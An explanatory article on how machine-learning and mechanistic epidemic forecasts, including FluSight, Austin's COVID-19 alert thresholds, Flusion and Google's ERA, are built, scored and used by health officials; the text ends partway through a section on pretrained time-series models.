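# Machine-learning forecasts in public-health decisions: reliability, over-trust and oversight

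## What an epidemic forecast is and how it reaches a decision-maker

An epidemic forecast gives probabilities for the future value of a disease measure, such as infections, deaths or weekly hospital admissions, at a given time and place. Health agencies and hospitals use forecasts to plan staffing, vaccination, supplies and restrictions. They need forecasts because ordinary disease surveillance counts only past cases, and hospitals admit new patients while agencies are still counting last week's.

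The longest-running epidemic forecasting effort in the United States is now called FluSight. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public-health agency, has run it to forecast influenza since the 2013–14 season. It is a forecast hub, a project that collects forecasts from many teams in one format before anyone knows the outcome, then scores them.

### Forecast, nowcast and scenario projection

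Lutz, Huynh and colleagues (2019), in *Applying infectious disease forecasting to public health*, define a forecast as a "quantitative, probabilistic statement about an unobserved event, outcome, or trend", conditional on data already available. A number with no indication of how wrong it might be does not meet this definition.

On 11 November 2026, CDC issued a forecast that gave a range for the number of influenza patients US hospitals would admit in Thanksgiving week, Sunday 22 to Saturday 28 November. By Monday 30 November the week was over, but CDC had not yet published a count. An estimate of the full total made that day, corrected for reports that had not yet arrived, would have been a nowcast, which is an estimate of the present level of disease.

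A scenario projection estimates what would happen if stated assumptions held, without claiming that they will. For example, an analyst might ask how many people hospitals would have admitted in the same week if half of US children had received a flu vaccine by the end of October. The actual share was about 32%, according to AP's *US flu season surge*. A difference between the projection and the real count does not by itself show that the projection was wrong, because the assumptions may not have held. Evaluators have to check the assumptions against events before they can judge the number.

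The labels on forecasts can mislead. Lutz and colleagues describe FluSight's older format, in which teams predicted the percentage of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. Data for week 50 of the year came out in week 51, and teams used them to make forecasts in week 52. The "one week ahead" target was therefore the previous week, and "two weeks ahead" was the current week. Only the three- and four-week targets were in the future, so an official who took "two weeks ahead" to mean two weeks from today would have mistaken an estimate of the current week for a forecast.

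### The models behind the numbers

Some teams forecast with mechanistic models, which use equations for how people become infected, recover and gain immunity. The simplest kind divides the population into susceptible, infectious and recovered people and sets the rates at which they move from one group to the next. Its usual weakness, as Lutz and colleagues note, is that it assumes everyone mixes equally with everyone else, even though children and pensioners have different patterns of contact.

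A machine-learning model learns patterns from past data without being given equations for how infection spreads. For example, it might learn that a certain rise in emergency visits tends to precede a rise in hospital admissions. It needs data from enough past seasons, and CDC shows no US hospital admissions data from 27 April to 31 October 2024, when it paused mandatory reporting. AI can also help to build the forecasting model. In the 2025–26 season, a model from Google came first of 39 in FluSight, according to Webtekno's *Google Yapay Zekâsı Gribe Yönelik Hastane Yatışlarını Tahmin Etmede Zirvede*. Google developed it with Empirical Research Assistance, an AI tool that generates algorithms for scientific problems.

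An ensemble is a forecast made by combining several models, often by taking the median of their predictions. Ensembles typically predict better than a single model, and CDC publicises figures from one. CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* (2026) lists 46 eligible forecasts from 36 groups for 11 November. Google, the previous season's winner, is not among the listed contributors, so the ensemble available to officials that week did not include its forecast.

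Every model also needs a baseline for comparison, which is a deliberately simple forecast, usually that next week will resemble this week. A baseline takes almost no effort to produce, so a sophisticated model that cannot improve on it has no practical use.

Most forecasts reach the reader as a prediction interval, a range that should contain the later observed value with a stated probability, such as 95%. If a team's 95% intervals are well calibrated, about 95 in every 100 will contain the outcome. Hubs score teams on these intervals as well as on their central estimates.

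### From the hospital to the official

The path starts with hospitals, which must report their laboratory-confirmed influenza admissions each week to the National Healthcare Safety Network, a national reporting system. This count leaves out flu patients who were never tested. CDC's *Preliminary Estimated Flu Disease Burden 2025-2026 Flu Season* explains that the agency corrects for missed tests in its separate estimates of the season's total burden. Those estimates come from a sample of counties in 14 states with about 10% of the population, and Infobae's *La gripe se dispara en EEUU antes del invierno* (2026) warns against confusing that sample with the national count. The forecasts predict the national count of confirmed admissions, so it would be a mistake to check them against the burden estimates, which are higher by design.

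Hospitals also report late or incompletely. When CDC issued its forecast on 11 November, fewer than 80% of hospitals nationwide, and in each of 30 states, had sent complete data for the latest week. CDC cautioned that low reporting could affect the validity of the forecasts.

The agency then takes days to compile and publish the reports. CDC released the count for the week ending 21 November, 13,682 admissions, on 30 November, as International Business Times' *Flu Cases Surge Across US as CDC Data Shows Hospitalizations Jump* reported. The Thanksgiving holiday had delayed it. By then another week had passed, with more than 18,000 admissions. The published figures are also preliminary, and late reports can change them. During the 2025 federal government shutdown, national flu reporting stopped altogether for nearly two months, and states had to pause their dashboards or rely on internal data,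 according to Becker's Hospital Review's *ED flu visits rise in children*.

Next the teams run their models and submit predictions. For the Thanksgiving forecast, the admissions data ended on 7 November, so the teams were predicting three weeks past their last observation. They also make judgements that aren't visible in the submitted numbers. Predictive Science, one of the FluSight contributors, fits its model state by state and combines the results into a national forecast. It substitutes a simple statistical model for states with few admissions, or when its staff think the coming trend is highly uncertain. Forecasts under one model name can therefore come from different methods in different places and weeks.

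The hub combines the teams' submissions into an ensemble forecast, which hides disagreement among them. If half the teams predict that admissions will peak next week and the other half predict a steep climb, the median may fall between the two, on a course that hardly any team thought likely. CDC lets visitors to its chart select individual models, but a busy official will probably see only the ensemble. CDC warns that although ensembles have been among the most accurate forecasts, they "may not reliably predict rapid changes in disease trends".

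Analysts then write a summary, which omits most of the forecast's detail. In CDC's *Weekly US Influenza Surveillance Report* (2026), published on 30 November, the admissions forecast takes up two sentences some way down a list of key points. They give a likely increase in admissions and a range of 10,900 to 41,400 for the week ending 12 December. They leave out the central estimate, the probability attached to the range and every state's figures, though a link leads to the full forecast. Regional centres also write summaries. The situation report from ACCIDDA, the Atlantic Coast Center for Infectious Disease Dynamics and Analytics, reprints the ensembles of three hubs, for COVID-19, influenza and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), and includes a warning that its latest data may be older than the report's date.

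The last step is the decision itself, which may be based on recent case counts rather than a forecast. On 2 December 2026 Duke Health, a hospital system in North Carolina, announced that from 7 December it would admit no more than four visitors per inpatient at a time and, with few exceptions, none under 12. It gave rising respiratory illness as the reason, according to Infobae's *Algunos hospitales de Estados Unidos limitan el ingreso de visitantes* (2026). Oklahoma moved flu into its high-risk category after recording 1,538 diagnoses and 126 hospitalisations in one week. Press accounts of both decisions cite illness already observed and don't mention a forecast. Officials may well have looked at one in private, but on the public record both decisions were reactions to counts, which are always delayed.

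### Reading the Thanksgiving 2026 forecast

Shortly before the holiday, RTTNews (2026) reported that CDC expected 9,200 to 36,100 people to enter hospital with flu during Thanksgiving week. CDC's own page gives a range of 8,300 to 34,400 for the week ending 28 November. An earlier RTTNews story, *CDC Warns Of Rising Flu Activity Across US As Hospitalizations Increase* (2026), had the correct figures.

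The other range most likely belongs to the following week. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of December 10, 2025* (2025) and CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of March 11, 2026* (2026) both run to a Saturday 17 days after their date, as does the forecast of 11 November. On that pattern, a forecast made on 18 November would have run to 5 December. The slip was small, but it shows why reports of a forecast should include the day the teams made it, the last day of data it used and the week it describes.

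| Forecast made | Week ending | Forecast range of admissions | Reported admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2025 | 27 December 2025 | 5,400–26,800 | 33,301 |
| 11 November 2026 | 28 November 2026 | 8,300–34,400 | more than 18,000 |
| 18 November 2026 (inferred) | 5 December 2026 (inferred) | 9,200–36,100 | not yet published |
| 25 November 2026 (inferred) | 12 December 2026 | 10,900–41,400 | not yet published |

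In its written summary for Thanksgiving week, CDC calls 8,300 to 34,400 admissions "likely" but gives no probability for that range. The shaded bands on CDC's chart are prediction intervals, but someone who reads only the text can't tell how much confidence to place in the range. A hospital deciding how many spare beds to hold would plan differently for a 95% interval, which should miss about one week in 20, than for an 80% interval, which should miss about one in five.

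The top of the range is about four times the bottom. Hospitals had reported 9,584 admissions for the week ending 7 November, according to International Business Times' *US Flu Activity Keeps Climbing Ahead of Thanksgiving*, so the forecast covered everything from a modest fall to more than a tripling, even though CDC judged an increase likely. The outcome is normally more likely to fall near the central estimate than near either end of such a range. Forecasts of a growing epidemic tend to stretch further above the central estimate than below it, so that estimate is not simply the midpoint. CDC plots the central estimate on the chart but omits it from the text.

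The range does not estimate infections, since most people with flu never enter a hospital. It also cannot be divided among the states by population, because flu activity differs from state to state. In late November, cases were falling in Washington and California while 23% of flu tests in Texas came back positive. Adding up the top ends of all the state forecasts would not give the national top end either, because that sum assumes every state reaches its top end in the same week.

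The range also does not show how severe the season will be. CDC said in the same weeks that an early start does not necessarily lead to a higher peak. Lauren Ancel Meyers, who directs a flu-forecasting centre at the University of Texas, told AP that flu is "notoriously hard to predict" and that a much more severe wave was still possible.

On 4 December CDC reported more than 18,000 admissions for the latest week, according to Scripps News' *Flu season ramps up*. By CDC's schedule, that was the week ending 28 November. The count is preliminary but well inside the forecast range. A baseline model that carried forward the 9,584 admissions from early November would have had a central estimate of only about half the reported figure.

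### Too much trust and too little

One accurate forecast is weak evidence of reliability, and a CDC forecast from the previous winter was too low. On 10 December 2025, CDC forecast 5,400 to 26,800 hospital admissions for the week ending 27 December. Becker's Hospital Review's *When flu season may peak* reported at least 33,301 admissions that week, up from about 19,000 the week before. The count was roughly a quarter above the top of the forecast range, and it came during the kind of rapid change that CDC warns about.

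Over-trust means relying on a forecast more than its record justifies. A planner who treated 26,800 as a ceiling in December 2025 and kept no reserve for a higher number would have over-trusted the forecast, because the warning about rapid change was a reason to keep one.

Ignoring a good forecast can do as much harm as trusting a bad one. In November 2026, a planner who dismissed the ensemble as guesswork and staffed for the current level of admissions would have faced nearly twice as many patients within three weeks. CDC had said an increase was likely, and the forecast range extended far above what happened.

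The outcome alone is not enough to identify either error. Outcomes sometimes fall outside even a well-made 95% interval, so a hospital that used one sensibly and allowed for bad weeks did not over-trust it just because a bad week came. The fair test compares how much decision-makers relied on the forecast with how much reliance its record justified on the day they decided.

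## Which decisions use forecasts, and what the forecasts change

How much a forecast helps depends partly on how far ahead the decision must be made. A hospital that can bring in extra nurses at two days' notice has little use for a three-week forecast, because it can wait and see. The same forecast doesn't help a health department that must book vaccination clinics months ahead, because it doesn't extend that far.

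### Matching the forecast to the decision

Decisions differ in how much notice they need (the time between an order and its effect) and in how easily officials can undo them. If a decision takes effect quickly and is easy to undo, officials can usually follow current counts and adjust as they go. A forecast is more useful when the effect comes late or a mistake is hard to undo. The notice periods in the table are approximate.

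| Decision | Notice needed | Ease of reversal | What the forecast must supply | When current counts do as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staffing and beds | Days to three weeks | Easy, at the price of unused shifts | Occupied beds in one hospital or city, with intensive care separate | Admissions are steady, or extra staff can arrive within days |
| Moving supplies | Days to weeks | Partial, since nobody can recover used stock | Which areas will run short first | A central store can reach any area faster than demand grows |
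| Timing vaccination | Months | Hard once clinics have begun | The start of the season in a state or country | Recent seasons have all started at about the same time |
| Choosing trial sites | Months | Hard | Infections in each candidate area while the trial runs | The disease returns to the same places every year |
| Restricting contact | Two to three weeks | Easy in law, but lost income and schooling stay lost | The chance that local intensive care will overflow | Analysts have already worked out which count should trigger the order |

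Hospitals can often plan staffing from the admissions count alone. *Real-time pandemic surveillance using hospital admissions and mobility data* (Fox, Lachmann and colleagues, 2022) compared several measures in Austin, Texas, during the first year of COVID-19. Daily hospital admissions had a correlation of 0.94 with the number of patients in intensive care six days later. The correlation for confirmed cases never exceeded 0.68. A manager who could add intensive-care staff within six days could therefore have relied on admissions alone. The same team found that two simple statistical models, one of which just carries the latest value forward, were highly accurate while the epidemic was stable but failed when it grew exponentially or declined fast. A forecast is therefore most useful when a hospital needs more than a week's notice and the trend is changing.

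Even with an accurate forecast of total patients, a hospital still has to estimate how many will need intensive-care beds. In *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity*, Yang, Sürer and colleagues (2021) estimated that the share of Austin's COVID-19 inpatients who were in intensive care fell from 45% to 30% between March and August 2020. Applying the March share to a perfect forecast of total inpatients in August would have overstated the need for intensive-care beds by half.

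An agency that moves antivirals or ventilators between regions mostly needs forecasts that rank the regions correctly. The first shipment still goes to the right place if every regional forecast is 30% too high, but it goes to the wrong one if the top region has swapped places with another, even when the national total is exact.

Timing a vaccination campaign requires forecasts made much further ahead. US health experts usually urge people to get a flu shot before the end of October. The FluSight challenges that Lutz and colleagues describe opened in late October or early November, and one of their targets was the week in which the season would start. Even a perfect forecast of that week would have come too late to change the usual advice. The forecasts also improved as the season went on, when fewer decisions remained.

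In most years the calendar is a good enough guide to when to vaccinate against flu, but in one season flu spread unusually early in Texas. Lauren Ancel Meyers, a University of Texas modeller whose team has a new CDC grant to forecast flu, said that better modelling might have got people vaccinated a little earlier, according to Texas Public Radio's *Amid an active Austin flu season, a new UT project*. Such forecasts are most useful in unusual years, but Lutz and colleagues caution that they may be less accurate in those years because past seasons are a poorer guide.

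Researchers choosing sites for a vaccine trial also need to predict where a disease will spread, because recruiting participants takes months and the trial can show whether the vaccine works only if enough of them are exposed. The worst-hit town today may be a poor choice, because the wave may have passed and many residents may be immune by the time the trial begins. Past records can identify places where a disease is always present, but they may not show in which year a large outbreak will occur. Dengue, for example, follows a seasonal pattern in tropical areas, with much larger epidemics every few years.

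Restrictions on contact work slowly because infections take 11 to 12 days to become hospital admissions, according to Fox and colleagues. Admissions lead intensive-care numbers by another six days, so an order issued today will do little for intensive care until 17 or 18 days from now. Officials therefore have to act well before the beds are nearly full. To do that, they need either a forecast about three weeks ahead or a threshold on current admissions that allows for the delay, and Austin chose a threshold.

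### What US officials said in 2015

Before the pandemic, few people had asked whether health officials used forecasts. Doms, Kramer and Shaman (2018), in *Assessing the Use of Influenza Forecasts and Epidemiological Modeling*, surveyed members of three national public-health organisations in 2015. They received 51 responses and analysed 39, after removing people who worked outside public health or gave inconsistent answers. All 39 planned for flu outbreaks as part of their jobs.

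Of these respondents, 25 knew that flu forecasts existed and 18 had seen one in the past year. Eighteen used some kind of epidemiological model in their work, but those who had seen a forecast were no more likely to do so. Only eight had any direct contact with modellers, and one respondent wrote of models, "I did not know these existed". When asked what would improve communication, 26 wanted models more relevant to public-health questions.

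The survey asked about use in decisions only for forecasts from Columbia, the researchers' own university. Seven respondents said that they or their colleagues had looked at these forecasts, and two had used them in a decision. One said the forecasts had changed communication with the public and influenced preparations at a healthcare facility. The other said they had supported a regional risk assessment.

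This is a small sample of people who chose to reply, and the researchers don't know how many received the invitation. They expect that a random sample would have shown less use of models, since people interested in models were probably more likely to answer. The words "model" and "use" were also ambiguous, and "use" could have meant anything from glancing at a chart to running the software. Another weakness is that 14 people named Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu from web searches, as a source of their data, but 13 of them replied after Google had taken it offline.

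Four years later, there was still little evidence about how forecasts were used. Lutz and colleagues reported that CDC used them in talking points for its partners, weekly summaries for its leaders and messages to the public, but had no quantitative data on how anyone used them. Public messages can be issued at short notice and are easy to correct, so CDC could use forecasts this way at little risk. The survey describes a period before COVID-19 made forecasts familiar, so its percentages can't be taken as current.

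### Austin's staged alert system

Austin went further than most cities in tying restrictions to a model. In March 2020 it issued a stay-home order based partly on projections from the University of Texas. On 1 May the state made the city relax its rules. The mayor and the county judge, who heads the county's government, asked the university's modellers when the rules would have to be tightened again.

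Duque, Morton and colleagues (2020), in *Timing social distancing to avert unmanageable COVID-19 hospital surges*, used a mechanistic model to work out a first answer. In the model, the city could be either in a lockdown that cut transmission by 90% or in a relaxed state that cut it by 40%. The team searched for the number of daily admissions that should trigger a lockdown in order to minimize days in lockdown without running out of hospital beds. The best trigger was a seven-day average of 80 admissions until the end of September 2020 and 215 after that, which would have led to about 135 days of lockdown by September 2021. An arbitrary trigger of 50 would also have protected the hospitals, but it would have added more than 150 days of lockdown.

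These numbers depend on the optimistic assumption that the city could cut transmission to high-risk residents by 95%. With a cut of 80%, the best triggers fell to 30 and then 110 admissions, and time in lockdown rose to almost 350 days. Duque and colleagues state that they designed the triggers to keep hospitals working, not to minimise deaths. In the simulations, the optimised policy led to about 2,900 deaths, compared with 81 under an indefinite lockdown.

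Austin launched its alert system on 13 May 2020, with more stages than the two in that model. Yang and colleagues describe how they set the thresholds, using data up to October 2020:

1. They identified the tightest limit. Intensive care would fill before the ordinary wards, and local hospitals estimated that they could hold 331 COVID-19 patients there.
2. They estimated from local hospital data how far each of four stages would cut transmission, from 51% in the mildest (blue) to 78% in the strictest (red).
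3. They gave each day in a stage ten times the cost of a day in the stage below.
4. They ran 300 simulated epidemics and looked for the cheapest set of thresholds that kept intensive care within its limit in at least 95% of them.

The resulting thresholds were seven-day averages of 10, 20 and 120 admissions. In the model, passing 10 moved the city to yellow, with a mask mandate and partial limits on bars and indoor dining. Passing 20 moved it to orange, which ended indoor dining, and passing 120 moved it to red, a shelter-in-place order. The city would move down a stage when the average fell back below the same threshold, but only after at least two weeks in the current stage.

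In step 3, counting one day of red as equal to ten days of orange is a value judgement. A city that cared more about restaurants or less about schools might have picked a different ratio and got different thresholds.

Officials ran this system from day to day by comparing a published count with a fixed number, which required no forecast. The model was used earlier, to set that number. Its output at that stage was a set of scenario projections, which hold only if transmission falls by as much as they assume.

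Yang and colleagues tested the thresholds on 300 fresh simulations. Intensive care overflowed in 2.7% of them, and the median time in red was 14 days. Thresholds modelled on France's, which were based on the share of intensive-care beds occupied by COVID-19 patients, led to overflow in 38% of simulations and a median of 39 days in red. Criteria from the Harvard Global Health Institute, based on new cases, prevented overflow in every simulation but required 42 days in red. The comparison favours Austin's design because the researchers used the same model to set its thresholds and to test them, but it is still useful evidence that two sensible-looking rules can have very different consequences.

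The first serious problem arose in October 2020, when hospitals cut their estimate of intensive-care capacity for COVID-19 from 331 beds to 200 because they had more patients with other illnesses and were short of staff. The modellers recalculated and found that orange and red should start earlier. City leaders feared that a sudden change would damage public trust, so they delayed announcing it until admissions were rising.

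Austin moved to red on 23 December 2020. It opened an overflow site in a convention centre on 9 January, and the number of COVID-19 patients in intensive care peaked at 190 on 12 January, just under the new limit. Yang and colleagues conclude that the move to red prevented an overwhelming surge. The timing fits, since the peak came 20 days after the move, close to the 17 or 18 days expected from the delays. But the holidays had also ended, and residents may have grown more careful without being told to. A separate state order restricted restaurants and elective surgery from 10 January, probably too late to explain the peak, though it may have sped up the decline.

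The researchers also point to a lower death rate in Travis County, which includes Austin. By 22 March 2021 the county had reported 73 COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 residents, compared with 161 for Texas as a whole, 120 for Houston's county and 143 for Dallas's. The researchers did not adjust for age, income, housing or health, so we can't tell from the gap how much the alert system contributed. Austin's mayor and chief medical officer helped write this evaluation, which makes an independent one more desirable.

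Alongside the thresholds, the university published daily forecasts of hospital demand up to three weeks ahead. Fox and colleagues later found that the 95% prediction intervals for intensive care contained about 90% of the observed values one week ahead and 87% three weeks ahead, so the intervals were somewhat too narrow. The forecasts tended to be too high, especially at the peaks. In both the summer and winter waves, they indicated a possible overflow of intensive care that did not occur.

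Some forecasts may have been wrong because people acted on them and prevented some of the predicted admissions. As admissions climbed, city leaders tightened the rules and publicised the pessimistic forecasts to encourage caution, and the largest errors came shortly after the city entered its strictest stage. Fox and colleagues offer this explanation only as a possibility, and a model that was slow to reflect a turn in the epidemic would have made the same errors.

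### Showing that a forecast changed anything

It is hard to tell whether a forecast changed a decision, because an official who has seen an alarming forecast has nearly always seen alarming counts too. Nobody observes what the same official would have done with the counts alone. Asking afterwards helps only a little, since people tend to remember their reasons as tidier than they were. A department could learn more by writing down its plan before opening the forecast and then recording any change, though this would not show whether the change did any good.

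One claim from Abu Dhabi can't be assessed without such a record. In TechRadar's *How can AI help stop the next global disease outbreak*, an opinion piece, the undersecretary of the emirate's health department writes that AI indicated an early influenza season the previous year and highlighted the communities most at risk. The department then started its vaccination campaign earlier. If that is right, it is the kind of long-range decision for which counts are least useful. However, the undersecretary is describing the department's own success, and doesn't identify the model, state how far ahead the warning came, or give figures for vaccinations or illness. There is also no comparison with a similar place that kept to its usual date. The department may have been right to start early, but the account can't show that it would have acted differently without AI, or that fewer people fell ill.

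The best way to test what predictions change is to give them to some places at random and withhold them from others. Researchers in Rhode Island did this in PROVIDENT, a trial that used a machine-learning model to direct overdose prevention. The trial is relevant to what people do with predictions, but it offers no evidence about how well anyone can forecast an epidemic, because drug overdose is not an infection.

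The model ranked neighbourhoods by their risk of overdose deaths over the next six months and flagged the top 20%, which consistently contained more than 40% of the deaths that followed. In a trial from November 2021 to August 2024, researchers randomly assigned the state's 39 cities and towns to two groups, and an online map showed the flags in only one group. The team contracted with harm-reduction organisations to use the map when deciding where to do street outreach and hand out naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses (Gray, Krieger and colleagues, 2025, *Sometimes I’m interested in seeing a fuller story to tell with numbers*).

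The model flagged neighbourhoods both where users could see its flags and where the flags were hidden, so the researchers could compare places with similar predictions. Skinner, Neill and colleagues, in *Assessing User Engagement With an Interactive Mapping Dashboard for Overdose Prevention*, recorded whether any of the 36 users clicked on each neighbourhood during five periods. In the first, users clicked on 92% of the neighbourhoods with visible flags and 52% of those with hidden flags. After adjustment for past overdoses, poverty and other differences, a visible flag made a click 1.67 times as likely. The ratio was 2.41 in the fourth period but 0.97 in the last, when there was no detectable effect. In two of the three middle periods, the estimates were too imprecise to rule out little or no effect.

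The predictions changed where people looked, at least for a while, and probably drew some attention away from other places. In four of the five periods, users were less likely to open a never-flagged neighbourhood in the towns with visible predictions than in the towns without. A targeting tool should shift attention this way if its predictions are good, but the shift would do harm if they were bad.

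Clicks are weak evidence that deaths were prevented. Users completed planning or assessment surveys for only 84 neighbourhoods, and the study didn't measure whether outreach workers went anywhere different. The trial's main outcome was the rate of fatal and non-fatal overdoses per 10,000 residents. The investigators posted results to the trial registry on 9 April 2026, according to Syfrah (2021), a website that republishes registry records and has since updated this one. The lead investigator, Brandon Marshall, was due to discuss the findings two weeks later in a webinar, which the Australian research centre NDARC announced in *Neighbourhood-level forecasting to predict and prevent overdose deaths* (2026). Neither page gives the overdose rates, so the trial can't be counted as evidence that predictions saved lives or that they failed to.

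The rates will need careful reading, because three organisations provided most of the state's harm-reduction services and worked in both groups of towns. If they moved outreach workers from towns without predictions to towns with them, overdoses could fall in the towns with predictions and rise in the others. The trial would then show a difference between the groups even if overdoses had not fallen across the state as a whole.

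## How the models work and which have forecast best

A forecasting model's design affects how much past data it needs and what decisions its output can support. Flusion, from the University of Massachusetts Amherst, and Google's Empirical Research Assistance (ERA) have both produced leading entries in live flu forecasting. Researchers have tested language models and pretrained time-series models mostly on past data, with more mixed results.

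Hubs compare forecasts mainly by the weighted interval score (WIS), which penalises wide prediction intervals and misses, so lower is better. Relative WIS is a model's score divided by the baseline model's, and a value below 1 means the model beat the baseline.

### Flusion: learning from several places and data sources

Flusion's developers had very little data on what they wanted to predict, flu hospital admissions. Hospitals began reporting these to the national system in 2020, and flu almost disappeared for the next two years, so the system held only one normal season when the 2023–24 season started. The developers therefore added two older measures: the rate of confirmed flu admissions at a selected set of hospitals, and an estimate of the share of doctor visits that were for flu (Ray, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *Flusion*).

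The core of Flusion is a method called gradient boosting, which the team applied as follows:

1. They put the three measures on a common scale. They converted admissions to a rate per 100,000 people, took the fourth root of every measure so that large waves would not dominate, and adjusted for the usual level in each place.
2. They described each past week in each place with 114 features. These included the week of the season, the distance from Christmas, the population, the latest value, and how fast the measure had been rising or falling.
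3. They trained the model to predict the change from the latest value to the value up to four weeks later. Gradient boosting builds a long series of decision trees, which sort examples by questions such as "is it before Christmas?" and "is the measure rising?". Each new tree corrects part of the error that the earlier trees left, and the prediction is the sum of them all.
4. They repeated the training for 23 quantiles. A quantile is a value that the outcome should fall below with a stated probability, and pairs of quantiles form prediction intervals.
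5. For each quantile they fitted 100 versions of the model, each on a random 70% of the seasons, and took the median. They then converted the result back into admissions.

The training penalty in step 4 makes the quantiles differ. For the 90% quantile, a prediction that is 100 too low adds 90 points to the penalty, and one that is 100 too high adds only 10. The average penalty is therefore lowest when the model predicts a high value that the outcome should exceed about one time in ten.

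Because the model is trained on all places together, it can use patterns from one state to forecast another. However, when it forecasts Ohio, it uses only Ohio's recent figures, so a sudden rise in Michigan does not directly affect that week's forecast.

The final Flusion forecast averages this model with two others. One is a gradient-boosting model without the features that measure the current level of flu. The other is a simpler statistical model that predicts each week from a weighted sum of the previous eight.

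In live forecasts for 2023–24, Flusion had a relative WIS of 0.610, compared with 0.731 for the FluSight ensemble. Its 95% intervals contained 96.7% of outcomes and its 50% intervals contained 58.3%, so both were slightly too wide.

The team then removed parts of the system to see which mattered. The main gradient-boosting model alone scored 0.625, close to the full system. Training it separately for each state worsened the score to 0.780, and training it only on the new hospital data worsened it to 0.857. Both versions would have scored worse than the FluSight ensemble. The advantage came mostly from the extra data, so the same method probably wouldn't work as well for a health department with one short local record.

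Ray and colleagues had corrected the older measures for changes in testing and for illnesses that resemble flu, but the model did slightly better without those corrections. They caution that these results cover only one season, and that a model trained on decades of seasonal flu may do worse in a pandemic.

### ERA: an AI that writes forecasting programs

ERA uses a language model, but the language model doesn't make the forecasts. It writes ordinary computer programs that do. Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025), in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, describe the process:

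1. Researchers give the language model the task, the data and the scoring rule. They can add an idea, such as a summary of a published method.
2. The language model writes a program. The system runs it and scores its predictions on a validation period, which is a stretch of data kept out of the training.
3. The system selects one of the programs written so far and gives its code and score to the language model, which writes a new version.
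4. The system scores the new version, adds it to the collection and repeats the process. Improvement usually levels off after 300 to 1,000 programs.

Step 3 involves a choice between improving the best program and trying a neglected one. ERA gives each program a priority:

priority = r + (1/T) × √N / (1 + v)

Here r is the program's rank on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), T is the number of programs, v is the number of visits to this program, and N is the total number of visits across all programs. Each program starts with one visit and gains another each time the system writes a new version of it or of one of its descendants. Suppose there are 100 programs and 400 visits. A program with rank 0.95 and 19 visits has a priority of 0.96, while one with rank 0.90 and a single visit has a priority of 1.00. ERA picks the second, although its score is worse, because the first has probably been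 improved about as far as it can be.

On a flu forecasting task, Aygün and colleagues compared 128 steps of ERA's search with the best of 1,000 separate attempts by the same language model. ERA had the lower error with all five language models they tried. The difference was large for Gemini 3.1 Pro (72.7 versus 92.4) and negligible for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (84.6 versus 85.0). These scores come from the validation data that guided the search, so the programs would probably do worse on new data.

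The researchers ran ERA on the 2024–25 COVID-19 season after most of it was over. For each forecasting period, ERA developed a program and tested it on the previous six weeks, and the researchers then scored its predictions for the weeks that followed. Its average WIS across 52 states and territories was 26, about 10% lower than the official COVID-19 Forecast Hub ensemble's 29.

That comparison favours ERA, because the team used data as they stood on 1 May 2025, while the hub's forecasters had only incomplete early reports. In *Forecasting Season 2024/25 Summary*, Shemetov and Weber (2025) reran one of Carnegie Mellon University's own flu models on the latest data instead of the data available at the time. With no change in its design, the model generally beat every other model by a good margin. More complete data could therefore account for some or all of ERA's 10% advantage.

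Aygün and colleagues also report that 14 ERA programs beat the COVID-19 ensemble. This result covers only three forecast dates, and the 14 were the best of a much larger set, so luck may have put some of them ahead. How ERA produced them is more informative. The team asked it to rebuild eight models from brief public descriptions, and six of the rebuilt versions beat the originals. They then asked it to combine pairs of models into 26 hybrids, 11 of which beat both of the models they combined. The successful hybrids often joined a model of the usual seasonal pattern with one that follows recent weeks. Another joined a mechanistic model with a statistical one, so users can't assume that a program written by an AI is a particular type of model.

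Google's live forecasts are a better test, since nobody knew the outcomes when the team submitted them. The company joined FluSight in November 2025 and later added forecasts for COVID-19 and RSV. Google Research (2026) reported in April that its forecasts were at or near the top of public leaderboards for flu and COVID-19. Nicholas Reich, who runs the leaderboards, consults on Google's project and helped develop Flusion. This is a conflict of interest, but FluSight's submissions are public, so other researchers can recalculate the scores.

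Webtekno reports that Google came first of 39 models in the final ranking for 2025–26, and attributes the ranking to CDC. Google's own mid-season account makes this plausible. Webtekno says Google's forecasts came closest to the actual admissions but doesn't give the score, the margin or the ensemble's position, so Google's lead could be clear or very small.

### Language models as forecasters

PandemicLLM, which researchers at Johns Hopkins and Duke universities published in 2025, uses a language model to forecast COVID-19 hospitalisations in US states. The model receives a written description of each state's population, current COVID-19 policies and circulating variants. A smaller neural network converts recent hospital figures into a form the model can process alongside the text. The researchers trained the language model to choose one of five answers, from a substantial decrease in hospitalisations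 to a substantial increase, for one week and three weeks ahead.

PandemicLLM can use information that doesn't fit easily into a table of numbers. If a new variant appears, the researchers can add a description of it to the model's text input, whereas a model like Flusion would need a new numerical feature and past examples of the variant's effect. The team tested PandemicLLM on all 50 states over 19 months of the pandemic and reported better results than existing models.

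The output is less useful for planning than a hub forecast, because a hospital can't work out how many beds to prepare from "substantial increase". The test was also retrospective, and people had written about the pandemic at length. If a language model's original training text included later accounts of the same months, the model could have learned the outcome before the test began. Submitting forecasts live, before the outcome is known, would rule this out.

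Language models have done poorly when researchers gave them only the numbers. *Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting* (Jafari, Fox and colleagues, 2026) tested TimeLLM, which translates a series of numbers into a form that a language model can read. For flu-like illness one week ahead, TimeLLM's mean squared error (lower is better, and large misses count heavily) was 10.4 without training on flu data and 0.337 with it. An LSTM, a much smaller neural network of an older type, had an error of 0.122.

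These results are compatible with those for PandemicLLM, because Jafari and colleagues gave TimeLLM no information about policies or news. The LSTM forecast much better than TimeLLM from the numerical data, which suggests that any advantage of language models comes from the extra information they can use.

### Pretrained time-series models

A pretrained time-series model learns general patterns, such as trends and seasonal cycles, from a large dataset that may be unrelated to disease. Researchers can then apply it to flu directly or train it further on flu data. This is attractive for a new disease or a new reporting system, where there is little past data to learn from.

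Jafari and colleagues compared how well 17 neural-network models forecast flu-like illness in the US one to four weeks ahead. They used about 20 years of data from ten federal health regions, training the models on earlier years and testing them on later ones. They gave the models only the figures available on each forecast date, to avoid the problem with revised data.

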